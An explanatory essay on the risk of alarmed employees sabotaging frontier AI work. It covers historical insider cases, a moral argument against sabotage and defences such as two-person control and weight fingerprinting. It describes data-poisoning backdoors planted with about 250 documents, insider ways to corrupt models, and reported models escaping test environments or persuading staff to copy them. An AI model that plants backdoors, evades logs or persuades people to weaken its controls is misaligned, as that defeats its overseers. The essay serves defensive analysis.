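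CPNI's figure of 20% does not measure how many employees objected to their own organisation's work, because "ideology" can cover religion, nationalism and animal rights. General dissatisfaction with the employer reportedly played a part in all 120 cases, but some dissatisfaction is probably common among employees anywhere.

CPNI's more useful finding is that about three-quarters of the acts were by employees who had no malicious intent when they joined, and many had been in the organisation for some years. The figure comes from *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014), a guide now issued by CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The finding fits the case that worries security researchers, in which someone joins an AI developer to make the technology safe and later loses faith in the company. Recruitment checks would find nothing wrong with such a person, who would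 not yet intend any harm.

### The critical path

The critical-path model is the best-known account of how an ordinary employee becomes dangerous. Shaw and Sellers set it out in the CIA's journal in 2015, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, drawing on cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace killings. Its four elements tend to accumulate in a rough order: personal predispositions, stress, concerning behaviour and a poor response by the organisation.

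Predispositions are characteristics a person brings to the job, such as illness or addiction that affects judgement, difficulty getting along with other people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile or competing interests. Of 24 convicted American spies in one review, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers state that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but add that only a small minority of people with these characteristics ever commit such acts.

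This is the weakest part of the model for ideological cases. It does not fit McCauley and Moskalenko's mentally healthy, "caring-compelled" attackers. The list of predispositions is also so long that an investigator who already knows someone is guilty will nearly always find one that applies.

Stress comes next, whether from a personal event such as a death or divorce, from debt, or from work. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over secrets. Some of this increase is probably due to the longer period, which allowed more time for a poor review or a quarrel. For an alarmed researcher, the stress might come from a release she considers reckless, which the company would record in a personnel file as a success.

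In the sabotage cases, 80% of insiders had attracted attention beforehand through concerning behaviour, often by arriving late, missing work, arguing or doing their jobs badly. In 31% of cases somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew about the insider's plans or activities. It is encouraging that a friend or manager often had a chance to step in, although many harmless people are also late and argumentative.

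The last element is the organisation's response. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it poorly, or react so harshly that they make matters worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he began hacking into its systems, and after being caught he said he was motivated by how abruptly and rudely security staff had treated him when he left. He may have been making excuses, but his account fits the American finding that dismissal was the most common trigger. This is also the most practical part of the model, because employers can control how they treat an employee, unlike what happened in her childhood.

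Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents in 2010. They list psychological problems, bullying and long-standing links with hackers as predispositions, and family breakdown, lost jobs and trouble in the army as stressors. Her concerning behaviour included posting a video of the inside of a secure facility and reacting violently to counselling about her performance. The army had ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and a psychologist's advice not to deploy her. After the violent episode, it took away her weapon but did not remove her access to classified information.

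The army missed chances to act. But the analysis lists gender identity disorder, as psychiatrists then called it, among Manning's predispositions, although almost nobody with that diagnosis has leaked anything. It also leaves out what she thought of the war. The facts it does include might lead someone to expect her to harm the army, but they don't explain why she sent documents to WikiLeaks rather than selling them to a foreign government or damaging computers.

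The model is also based on people who were caught, and someone who planned quietly and showed no distress would be less likely to be among them. Shaw and Sellers admit that the science is at an early stage and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. Martin and Mercer similarly find limited evidence that much of personnel security as a whole works.

A calm, well-liked researcher who came to fear her own work might show none of the listed signs except that she had started to object. NPSA's guide says "ethical concerns" may make an employee more vulnerable to becoming an insider, but it also warns that organisations become more vulnerable when staff have no effective way to voice discontent. A manager who read only the first point could easily conclude, wrongly, that staff should be discouraged from objecting.

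### Sabotage for a cause

Cases of employees who damaged their workplace for political or moral reasons are rare enough to discuss individually, and several of the best known took place at nuclear power plants.

In the spring of 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, two trainee operators damaged dozens of fresh fuel assemblies at the Surry plant in Virginia. A jury convicted both men, and a judge sentenced them to two years in prison. The men said they wanted to expose poor security and unsafe conditions. Their explanation is believable, because the damage would have achieved little else. They evidently thought that wrecked fuel would get the attention that a complaint would not, and unlike saboteurs who hide their work, they needed people to find out about it.

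Rodney Wilkinson worked at Koeberg, a nuclear plant under construction near Cape Town, and opposed apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule. He took plans of the plant to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, which persuaded him to go back and attack the plant himself. In December 1982 he bombed it and left the country. The reactors were not yet running and nobody was hurt, but the damage reportedly delayed the project by more than a year. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later granted him amnesty.

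Koeberg is probably the clearest case of ideologically motivated sabotage by an insider, and it shows that such an act can seriously delay a large technical project. But it is a poor match for the lone researcher. Wilkinson had an organisation that chose the target with him, trained him and gave his act a purpose beyond the plant. Martin and Mercer consider insiders like him, with a capable group behind them, the most dangerous. The government had also closed lawful channels that are open to AI staff in a democracy, by banning the ANC and denying the black majority a vote.

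The French group CLODO, whose name stands for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, is closer to the AI case because it targeted computing. Between 1980 and 1983 it attacked computer companies and a local government data centre around Toulouse. In its statements, the group said its members worked in computing and therefore understood its dangers, especially the use of files to monitor and control the population. The police never publicly identified them. If its members did work in computing, then some computer workers had turned against their own industry because of what they knew about it. But no evidence shows that they attacked their own employers or used their access to do it, and they had the same reason as the organisers of Poison Fountain to present themselves as experts.

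Investigators often never learn the motive. In August 2014 someone deliberately damaged the steam turbine of the Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor stayed shut until December, and the damage cost more than €100 million. Investigators suspected an insider because few other people could have reached the equipment. No court has convicted anyone, and no group has credibly claimed responsibility.

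People have nevertheless suggested several explanations. Some suspected terrorism because a man who once worked at Doel for a contractor had gone to fight in Syria, but he left Belgium well before the sabotage. A quarrel at work would fit the American data. A political motive is also possible, because nuclear power was a divisive issue in Belgium. The silence afterwards is evidence against a protest like Surry, which depended on publicity, but not against sabotage by someone who only wanted the reactor shut down. Police could not establish the motive even though the act was obvious, the number of suspects was limited and the loss was very expensive. A company investigating a failed training run would usually have less information to work with.

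### Alarmed scientists in the Manhattan Project

AI researchers often compare themselves to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of those scientists also came to believe that their work endangered the world. They had the skill and access to interfere with it but responded in other ways, which are well documented.

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, and he resigned from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, rather than try to change the project from inside. He agreed not to tell colleagues his real reason. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, but he could show that much of it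 was false. He spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to start atomic research, used official channels and found them almost useless. In May 1945 he tried to reach President Truman but was sent to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unimpressed. In July he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Szilard expected little effect but wanted the scientists' moral objections on record. He sent the petition through the project's hierarchy, but army officials held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

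Szilard's case suggests that closed channels do not reliably drive people to sabotage. He had lost one decision but could still influence others. After the war he lobbied Congress, and he and other scientists helped to defeat a bill that they feared would leave atomic energy under military control.

Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet representatives in New York in 1944. He later said he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. He is not known to have raised this fear with anyone in authority. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began passing information in 1941, before he joined the American project. He trusted Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other, so he is unlikely to have expected a British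 official to sympathize.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had a worry similar to Hall's. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished, to try to prevent an arms race. They rejected the idea, and Churchill wondered whether Bohr ought to be locked up. Hall almost certainly knew nothing of this, but he might have felt justified if he had.

There is no known case of an alarmed scientist sabotaging the Manhattan Project. Army security officers investigated many fires, breakdowns and other accidents, but found no sabotage. For most of the war, the scientists thought that delay might let Hitler get the bomb first, so even the uneasy ones had a strong reason to work hard. Hall and Fuchs had a further reason, since a failed project would have left them with no secrets worth passing on, and Fuchs was a valuable member of the team. AI researchers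 who fear that a less careful rival will develop powerful AI first are in a similar position, because damaging their own company's work might only help the rival.

The nearest thing to a claim of sabotage by a worried physicist comes from Germany's wartime atomic bomb project. After the war, some writers suggested that Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues had deliberately held back the bomb, and the journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg had quietly killed the project. Most historians are unconvinced. British intelligence secretly recorded the German physicists reacting to the news of Hiroshima, and the recordings suggest that Heisenberg had not properly worked out how much uranium a bomb needed. Although Heisenberg is one of the most closely studied scientists of the century, people have argued for decades over whether he was obstructing the project or had made a mistake,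 and his own later hints did not settle it.

### Manning and Snowden

Manning gave up on the chain of command after an incident she described in an online chat. She had been asked to help with the case of 15 people whom the Iraqi police had detained for printing supposedly dangerous literature, which she found to be a criticism of corruption in the prime minister's government. When she told an officer, he did not want to hear about it and told her to help the police find more detainees. She said she saw things differently from then on. She later told a military court that she had hoped to start a public debate about American foreign policy and the role of the military. She tried two newspapers before she turned to WikiLeaks.

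Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of documents about mass surveillance in 2013. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, he explained that he had gradually become disillusioned and was frustrated that his ethical concerns were ignored. He has said that he raised them with more than ten officials. The NSA disputed this and released a single email, in which he asked which laws took precedence over others. Nobody outside the agency can easily check who is right, because informal conversations leave no record. Either way, his decision to leak depended on what he believed about the internal channels for raising concerns, and he had also seen the government prosecute Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained internally before speaking to a reporter.

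Neither Manning nor Snowden is known to have corrupted or disabled the systems they used. Both wanted to inform the public, Manning about civilian deaths and Snowden about surveillance, and sabotage would not have done that. An employee who objects to a project's secrecy has a strong reason to leak, but for one who objects because the project may succeed, a leak helps only if other people then stop it.

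Famous cases like these also inevitably favour disclosure, because a successful secret saboteur would remain unknown. Snowden's comments on sabotage are therefore useful. In his first interview with *The Guardian*, he said that someone in his position who merely wanted to harm the United States could have shut down the surveillance system in an afternoon, but that this was not his intention. He may well have exaggerated how easy this would have been. But he had evidently considered what his access would let him destroy, and he still chose to publish documents and identify himself as their source.

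## Why might an alarmed employee sabotage the work instead of resigning or speaking out?

Snowden leaked documents because he thought the people who read them could still put things right. The researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage doubts that an alarmed AI employee would have the same confidence, and argues that such a person might see more point in disrupting the work than in exposing it. He knows of no actual case, so he presents this as a possibility to prepare for. How likely it is depends on what people at these companies believe and how they have acted on those beliefs so far.

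### Building what they fear

An employee at a frontier AI developer who said that the product might kill everyone might well be agreeing with her managers, whereas in most industries she would be contradicting them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals match what people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put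 the risk of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Coxon's complaint, narrower than the headlines suggested, was that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the race would make it do later. Axios called him a whistleblower, though he had reported no specific wrongdoing.

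Employees have also spoken out in groups. In 2024 several current and former staff signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so signing was hardly rebellious. The employees also asked only for the means to slow down, which someone can want without expecting a catastrophe.

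No good survey of these companies' employees seems to exist, so the nearest evidence comes from AI researchers in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Staff at frontier developers could be more worried than these researchers, because some of them joined to work on safety, or less worried, because they chose to build the technology.

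A workplace where alarm is normal probably makes sabotage less likely in one way and more likely in another. An employee can admit her fears over lunch without becoming an outcast, and colleagues who share them can argue with her about what to do. But she also keeps hearing from people she respects that their work may end the world. Veilleux-Lepage points out that Theodore Kaczynski had to build his case from fairly obscure academic books, whereas an AI employee can find hers in her chief executive's speeches. She would only have to add that lawful channels are closed and that she must act herself. Those are enormous additions, though, and very few of the people who have heard the speeches seem to have made them.

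### From disclosure to disruption

Veilleux-Lepage wants to explain why an AI insider might turn to violence when Manning and Snowden turned to disclosure. His argument has roughly four premises, and he leaves the last of them mostly implicit:

1. Disclosing a danger helps only if institutions respond by correcting course.
2. The alarmed insider believes they can no longer do so in the time available.
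3. The harm she expects is irreversible, so nobody could repair it afterwards.
4. Disruption could stop the harm or meaningfully delay it.

An employee who believes all four premises will think disruption is more useful than a leak, whether or not the premises are true. She could act on that belief without violence, for example by corrupting a training run, so the argument is a better reason to worry about sabotage than about the political violence Veilleux-Lepage set out to explain.

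The first premise is reasonable, but it compares sabotage only with leaking. Snowden had to break the law to make his case because the surveillance programmes were secret, whereas the claim that AI might kill everyone is already public. Coxon released no documents, and his resignation post had more than 115 million views by the following day. An employee who fears the whole enterprise can also resign and speak publicly without committing a crime. She would need to leak only if her company were hiding something specific.

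Public alarm also seemed to have some effect that month. Within about a week of the resignation, Amodei had published a plan for slowing development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which in Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed "pacing", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei. Coxon probably deserves only a little of the credit, since OpenAI had set out its own proposals days before Amodei's essay. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real systems.

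Most of the alarmed employees who have spoken publicly act as if there is still time. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that do not yet exist, which would be pointless if they thought it was too late to build them. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described the race as deadly and concluded that "we must coordinate" to slow it down. Coxon objected to private companies making such decisions alone, which suggests he thought somebody else could still make them.

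This evidence is biased, however, towards people who still have some hope, because someone who had given up on persuasion would be less likely to sign a statement or talk to a reporter. Events could also make the second premise easier to believe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that no new laws were needed. Two months after Amodei's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused his company of rushing towards AI that can build itself. If the promises of September are not kept, more employees may decide that institutions have failed, and they might be right. Even then, some would presumably give up and leave, as some animal-rights campaigners did when their campaign was failing.

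Few alarmed employees would dispute that extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to be careful with any drastic act, including sabotage. An employee who estimates a 10% chance of extinction still sees a 90% chance of survival, and many worried staff think AI could also do enormous good. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says so in its opening sentence. A saboteur who mistakenly made a catastrophe more likely could not undo that.

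The fourth premise looks weakest, because many alarmed employees already reject the reasoning behind it. They say they keep working because a rival would take their company's place if it stopped. If a whole company could not make the world safer by stopping, one employee could hardly do so by delaying its work by a few months.

Sabotage might do little to delay a dangerous capability. If the leading developer is *k* months ahead of its nearest rival in reaching that capability, and sabotage sets the leader back *d* months, the world reaches it later by the smaller of *d* and *k*. With a lead of one month, a three-month setback delays the capability by one month and leaves the rival two months ahead. Sabotage at any company other than the leader doesn't delay it. An employee might still want to slow her own company if she thought it much more reckless than the rival, but she would need to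 be right about both companies, and she has seen only one from the inside.

### The moral case for sabotage

Even someone convinced that sabotage would work might think it wrong. Environmental philosophers have argued for decades about whether sabotage can be justified. In a 1990 article, the philosopher Michael Martin defined ecosabotage as an illegal act, done secretly and out of moral or religious concern, that aims to stop or slow something the person believes will damage the environment. The secrecy separates it from civil disobedience, which most philosophers think must be done openly. Martin thought appeals to a higher law failed to justify ecosabotage. He was more sympathetic to a utilitarian defence, which weighs good consequences against bad ones, but he found that saboteurs such as Dave Foreman had not completed this weighing for particular acts.

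Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, went further in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argued that climate activists should damage fossil-fuel property, while taking care not to hurt people, because decades of peaceful campaigning had failed to stop emissions from rising. An alarmed AI employee could borrow from both writers to argue that the harm is grave, other methods have failed, sabotage will probably work, the damage is small compared with what it prevents, and nobody will get hurt.

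Her claim about grave harm is the easiest to defend, since nothing is graver than human extinction. The probability is harder to defend. Malm could point to measured emissions and a well-established science of their effects, but Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and other experts give figures far below it. A utilitarian might reply that even a tiny probability is enough. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which seems to excuse almost any damage to a company's computers. But raising the risk by the same amount causes 8,000 deaths on average, and nobody can tell in advance whether a particular act of sabotage would raise or lower it. An uncertain but serious risk is a good reason for regulation, because lawmakers, unlike a secret saboteur, have to defend a rule in public and can repeal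 it if it turns out to be mistaken.

She would also struggle to show that sabotage was a last resort. Malm could point to decades of climate summits and marches, but the campaign to slow AI is young, and some of the people running the industry say they support it. An insider also has options that a pipeline protester lacks. She can refuse a task, argue with the people who set policy, or resign and have the press listen to her. Her best answer is that she doesn't have decades and may run out of time if she tries everything else first. This has some force, since "last resort" can't sensibly mean waiting until it is too late. But it excuses her only from trying methods that would probably fail, and a slow method won't necessarily fail.

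Companies tend to recover from sabotage, as Tesla did within about a week, and AI developers are used to training runs that go wrong. The bombing of the Koeberg nuclear plant caused a much longer delay, but the bomber had a liberation movement behind him. Malm's argument is about many people damaging property repeatedly until investors become afraid to invest. He criticised earlier ecological saboteurs for acting largely without a mass movement around them. A lone employee would be in much the same position, and she could probably act only once, because her colleagues would be looking for her afterwards.

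An employee who sabotages a model may hope to hurt nobody, but this is harder for her than for climate activists who deflate tyres. A car with a flat tyre stays where it is, but a company that does not notice the damage to a model may release it. People might then rely on it for medical questions or for the software that runs a hospital. If the company does notice, it will repair the damage, and she will have gained very little. Sabotage that stays hidden for longer might delay the project more, but it also increases the danger to people who had no part in the dispute. This should especially worry a frightened safety researcher, since a powerful model that behaves in ways its makers do not understand is close to what she fears.

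Sabotage could also hurt people who share her concern. Managers who discovered that a safety researcher had corrupted a model might well keep the rest of the safety team away from important systems. Politicians who already dislike AI regulation would have a new reason to dismiss its supporters. The size of these harms is hard to estimate, but any honest assessment of the consequences would include them, and a person planning alone would be tempted to leave them out.

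Planning alone also creates what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a drastic step on their own, whether anyone takes it depends on whoever judges it most favourably, and that person is quite likely to be mistaken. Suppose sabotage would do more harm than good, and 1,000 alarmed employees each consider it independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that it is justified, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Most people who reach that conclusion would still not act on it. But an employee who finds that she alone among her worried colleagues thinks sabotage is right should take their disagreement as evidence that she is wrong.

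The moral case for sabotage therefore seems to fail in any situation like the present one, mostly because it is unlikely to succeed and a hidden fault could hurt people. The case would be stronger in an emergency. An engineer who shut down a system because she believed it was about to cause harm, and immediately told everyone what she had done, might deserve thanks even if she had broken a rule. But she would be much more like a passenger pulling an emergency cord than a saboteur, because her colleagues could check her judgement within minutes.

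### What holds employees back

Employees who think their AI company is doing something wrong can leave rather than take part. Skilled researchers can usually find other work, and several have left over safety without leaving the field. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. Coxon left the industry altogether. Being able to leave easily makes employees feel less trapped, and many of the most disillusioned do leave. But it doesn't deter someone who has decided on sabotage, because that person has a reason to stay.

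Others stay because they think they can do more good from inside. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an account of what AI leaders and staff said that September, notes that Hubinger kept his job after giving his estimate. An employee who believes her research may prevent a disaster has a lot to lose from an act that would end her access to it. This reasoning can be self-serving, since it lets well-paid people keep their jobs with a clear conscience, but it probably restrains sabotage either way.

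The effect of pay is harder to judge. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Anyone waiting for shares to vest has a strong incentive to avoid trouble, and a setback to the company would make those shares worth less. But money is surely least persuasive to the people most relevant here, because someone willing to give up a fortune for her conscience might also give it up to sabotage the work.

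Criminal law also discourages sabotage, because a researcher who planned to spend the next ten years reducing the risk from AI could spend them in prison instead.

Many of the people an alarmed employee is likely to admire have rejected deception in the service of a good cause. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety research, had been misusing customers' money. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger responded with a post titled *We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work in AI safety. Hubinger wrote that he cared about humanity's future more than anything else in the world, but would still have refused to commit fraud for it. He was writing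 about financial fraud, but it is hard to see how someone who accepts his principle could defend deceiving her colleagues to ruin their work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer to predict that AI will kill everyone, rejects extreme acts on more practical grounds. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post, which many readers took as mostly serious, he wrote that no extreme, unethical act would really save the world. A year later he argued in *Time* for an international ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary. He was calling for force by states under a treaty, and he has said that violence by individuals would not help, though some critics thought the article might encourage violence. His reasoning may be a weaker restraint than Hubinger's, because it might not deter someone convinced she had found the one act that would work.

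Campaign groups also reject violence. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the training of more powerful models, keeps its protests lawful and peaceful. Stop AI blockades offices but is committed to non-violence, and it reported its own co-founder to the police. Employees have many lawful ways to join in. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) describes one, a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026. But most of these groups' rules cover violence or conduct at protests, so an employee thinking of secretly damaging a model could tell herself that they do not apply to her. It would help if the groups said explicitly that their rules also forbid secret sabotage.

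### Military contracts and attachment to a model

Employees who object to military work have a longer record of protest than those who fear extinction from AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Around a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 Google staff held sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 of them and kept the contract. Neither dispute is known to have led to sabotage, even though the second protest failed.

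Veilleux-Lepage's argument implies that leaks are more likely than sabotage in such disputes. Military use of AI is happening now, and the public can understand it without accepting a forecast about superintelligence. An employee with evidence that a model picked the wrong targets has good reason to think, as Manning did, that publishing it would change something. Sabotage could be more likely from someone who expects a particular system to kill people within days and sees no other way to prevent it, because for her, too, time would be short and the harm irreversible.

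Attachment to an AI system could lead an employee to steal it rather than sabotage the work. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, September 2026) presents five fictional scenarios in which an AI system persuades people to weaken the controls on it. In one, a security chief who has grown emotionally dependent on a model secretly keeps a copy of it when he learns that the company will probably replace it. He does not want to stop the company's work. Levy and colleagues add in a footnote that a few key people might instead come to believe that an AI is sentient and deserves to be free.

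The scenario is fictional, and there is little evidence about how likely it is. Levy and colleagues asked eight experts about all five scenarios. Typical ratings for four were "realistic" or higher, but the experts disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. Preserving models is a cheap way to partly address the motive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for as long as the company exists. An employee who fears the deletion of one of those models therefore has less reason to rescue it.

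## How do AI developers protect their systems from their own staff?

An AI developer can ease the fear that a model will be deleted by adopting a policy of storing it, but most motives for harming the company are harder to remove, such as the belief that AI could cause human extinction. The company has much more control over what its employees can access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk from insiders into means, motive and opportunity, and recommends that developers report on each to regulators. Most security measures limit opportunity. They apply equally to an idealist, a spy and someone with a grudge, so the company does not need to know which of them it employs.

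### Weaker models and hidden behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne point out that sudden damage to a model's weights is noticeable because developers save copies throughout training and record how well each one performs. Hidden behaviour is harder to find because it may appear only in circumstances that no tester creates.

In an interview for *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025), Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute said that a completely unresponsive model is fairly easy to detect, but one that is "just handicapped" is harder. He worried about models that become less helpful to particular groups of people. If an employee wanted to slow AI down, though, damage too slight to notice would probably not cause much delay.

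Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. Their "moderately likely" rating for insiders reflects both the threat of prison, which makes an insider less likely to try, and insiders' legitimate access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring, which make an attempt more likely to succeed. Their argument about success is much stronger than their argument about willingness. A senior engineer could clearly do harm, but neither their argument nor the record of incidents establishes how many would want to.

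AI developers are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly with the training data and model weights. A security programme that monitors only junior staff would miss some of the people with the most power to change a model.

### The 250-document experiment

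In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or pattern sets off. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant across models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. For the largest model, the malicious documents made up only about a millionth of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

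The result has limits. The researchers tested a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which they said was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne's illustrative frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many, so Nolan's headline about "even the largest" models goes beyond what the experiment tested. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data, which makes it less likely that size alone protects frontier models. However, Mavroudis told Nolan there was preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens the effect.

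The experiment is weaker evidence of a risk from insiders than it might seem, because if a few hundred documents are enough, an attacker may not need a job at the company. Anyone can publish text on the web. But outsiders cannot control whether a developer collects their text or filters it out, and an employee may know more about both. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies are well aware of poisoned web pages but underestimate the risk from their own staff. Better filters would help against both threats, but they will not be enough alone, since a filter that misses one bad document in a thousand could still miss many in a training set of trillions of words.

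### What each safeguard does against an insider

The simplest safeguard is to give employees access only to the systems their work requires. If every employee is equally likely to become a saboteur, cutting the number who can alter a training run from 2,000 to 100 reduces the expected number of saboteurs among them by 95%. But limiting access has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work of filtering training data among teams so that no ordinary member understands the whole process. They concede that this would reduce productivity, might produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who could still see everything.

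Access also tends to extend beyond employees. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's latest risk assessment, contractors at data-labelling firms improperly obtained a digital key to Anthropic's models in April 2026. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any model weights. Nothing suggests a political motive, but the contractors were insiders under CISA's definition even though they were not Anthropic employees.

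Two-person control requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. The US National Security Agency introduced such a rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing training data, updating the filters and releasing a model. It should work better against a lone idealist than against a spy ring, because a lone idealist would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. If a company of 10,000 has two would-be saboteurs and assigns reviewers at random, a change made by one has a 1 in 9,999 chance of being reviewed by the other. Inattentive reviewers are a far bigger weakness than conspiring ones. A reviewer who notices half of all harmful changes only halves the risk, and one who approves everything adds no protection.

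Tamper-proof logs are records that even an administrator cannot alter afterwards. They help investigators establish who did what, which can clear an innocent employee as well as identify a guilty one. They do not stop anyone directly, but they may deter a saboteur who expects to be identified, though not one who wants publicity, like the two trainees at the Surry nuclear plant.

Logs are useful only if someone checks that they are being recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside firms were by accident able to use Anthropic's models, and did use them, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to ai.rud.is.

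Reproducible training records would let an investigator repeat part of a training run and check whether the result matches. This would be the most direct way to tell sabotage from bad luck, but it is expensive. A complete record would include the weights, data and settings at every step. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes each, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would require a million terabytes. Training also involves some randomness, so two runs without sabotage can produce different results. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on making runs repeatable, because auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out sabotage.

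It is easier to check that a finished model has not changed. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with that of the model in use. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, says that sophisticated attackers might one day modify the company's models after training to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' own ends. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun digitally signing the text that models exchange inside the company, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. These checks would reveal if someone swapped or altered an approved model, but not if the model was already corrupt when the company approved it.

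Separation of duties addresses part of that gap by having different people build a model, test it and approve its release. An employee who corrupted the model would still have to get it past testers she did not control, and one who falsified a test would need other evaluators to miss the same problem. This matters most for safety tests, because customers notice a poor product but may never learn that a company misjudged a danger. Outside evaluators add a further check, since loyalty to colleagues is less likely to influence their results.

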